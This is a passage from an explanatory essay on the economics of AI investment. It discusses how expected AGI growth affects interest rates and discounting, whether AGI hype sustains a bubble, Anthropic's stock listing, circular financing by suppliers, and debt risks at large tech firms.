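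Building data centres adds demand for workers, materials and loans to an economy already close to full capacity, and Morningstar thinks this has helped push interest rates up. On that account, high rates reflect heavy current spending on AI, but they don't show that the spending will produce AGI.

Higher rates also reduce the present value of AI investments. Suppose AGI raised the discount rate from 10% to 31%, as the formula implies for growth of 30%. In the break-even example, the $800 billion a year would then be worth $1.9 trillion today instead of $3 trillion, and the probability of AGI needed to break even would rise from 11% to 21%. Chow and colleagues give a similar reason for not using share prices to forecast AGI: faster growth raises both future profits and the rate at which investors discount them.

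### Whether AGI talk inflates investment

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that economists, chief executives and politicians disagree about whether the AI boom is a bubble. In a bubble, buyers pay more for an asset than its likely profits can justify, often because they expect to resell it for more. Gary Marcus calls the industry's spending a "trillion dollar bet". He doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI, so he thinks investors are likely to be disappointed if AGI is what they are paying for.

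*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) explains how such a bet could last. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints, but AGI is promised to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so nobody can show that the promise has failed, and investors keep paying. The argument fits the vagueness of many company statements. But its evidence is what AI leaders have said, which cannot show how much less money they would have raised by promising only better software. The promise has also become easier to check, now that several leaders have given dates before 2030.

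Some investors probably did buy Anthropic's shares out of excitement. The analyst Lukas Muehlbauer told reporters that part of the demand might come from investors who didn't want to miss a rare opportunity, even though the company's long-term profitability is uncertain.

The main reply is that revenue is growing without AGI. Customers pay for existing coding agents and cloud computing, and Microsoft says that demand still exceeds what it can supply. Fitzgerald found no mentions of "superintelligence" when Amazon and Google presented their third-quarter results. Executives may believe things that they don't tell shareholders, but they evidently thought they could defend the spending without mentioning superintelligence. They can do so if steady progress is likely enough, as in the break-even example.

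However, revenue growth depends partly on beliefs about AGI. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned in the third quarter, so investors paid for more than half of its costs, including much of its computing. The companies that supply the computing count that spending as revenue. If investors lost faith in AGI and stopped funding OpenAI, some of the demand that seems to justify new data centres would disappear.

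In a related pattern, which critics call circular financing, suppliers invest in their own customers. Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and four other suppliers bought $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the listing. That is about 3% of what Anthropic has committed to spend, so the sale cannot account for much of the demand. But it does mean that these companies would lose money as both shareholders and suppliers if Anthropic failed.

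Debt would spread the losses further. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's has warned that AI spending could threaten the credit quality of six large companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft can absorb a bad investment more easily than Oracle, which another agency, S&P Global, has downgraded to one notch above junk.

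Morningstar argues that companies will earn a return on AI only if they eventually cut jobs, which had not happened by October. Otherwise, it expects AI spending to shrink. This leaves out the possibility that companies keep their staff and use AI to produce and sell more. In each case, the return depends on how much useful work AI does for paying customers, and a company can announce AGI without changing that amount.
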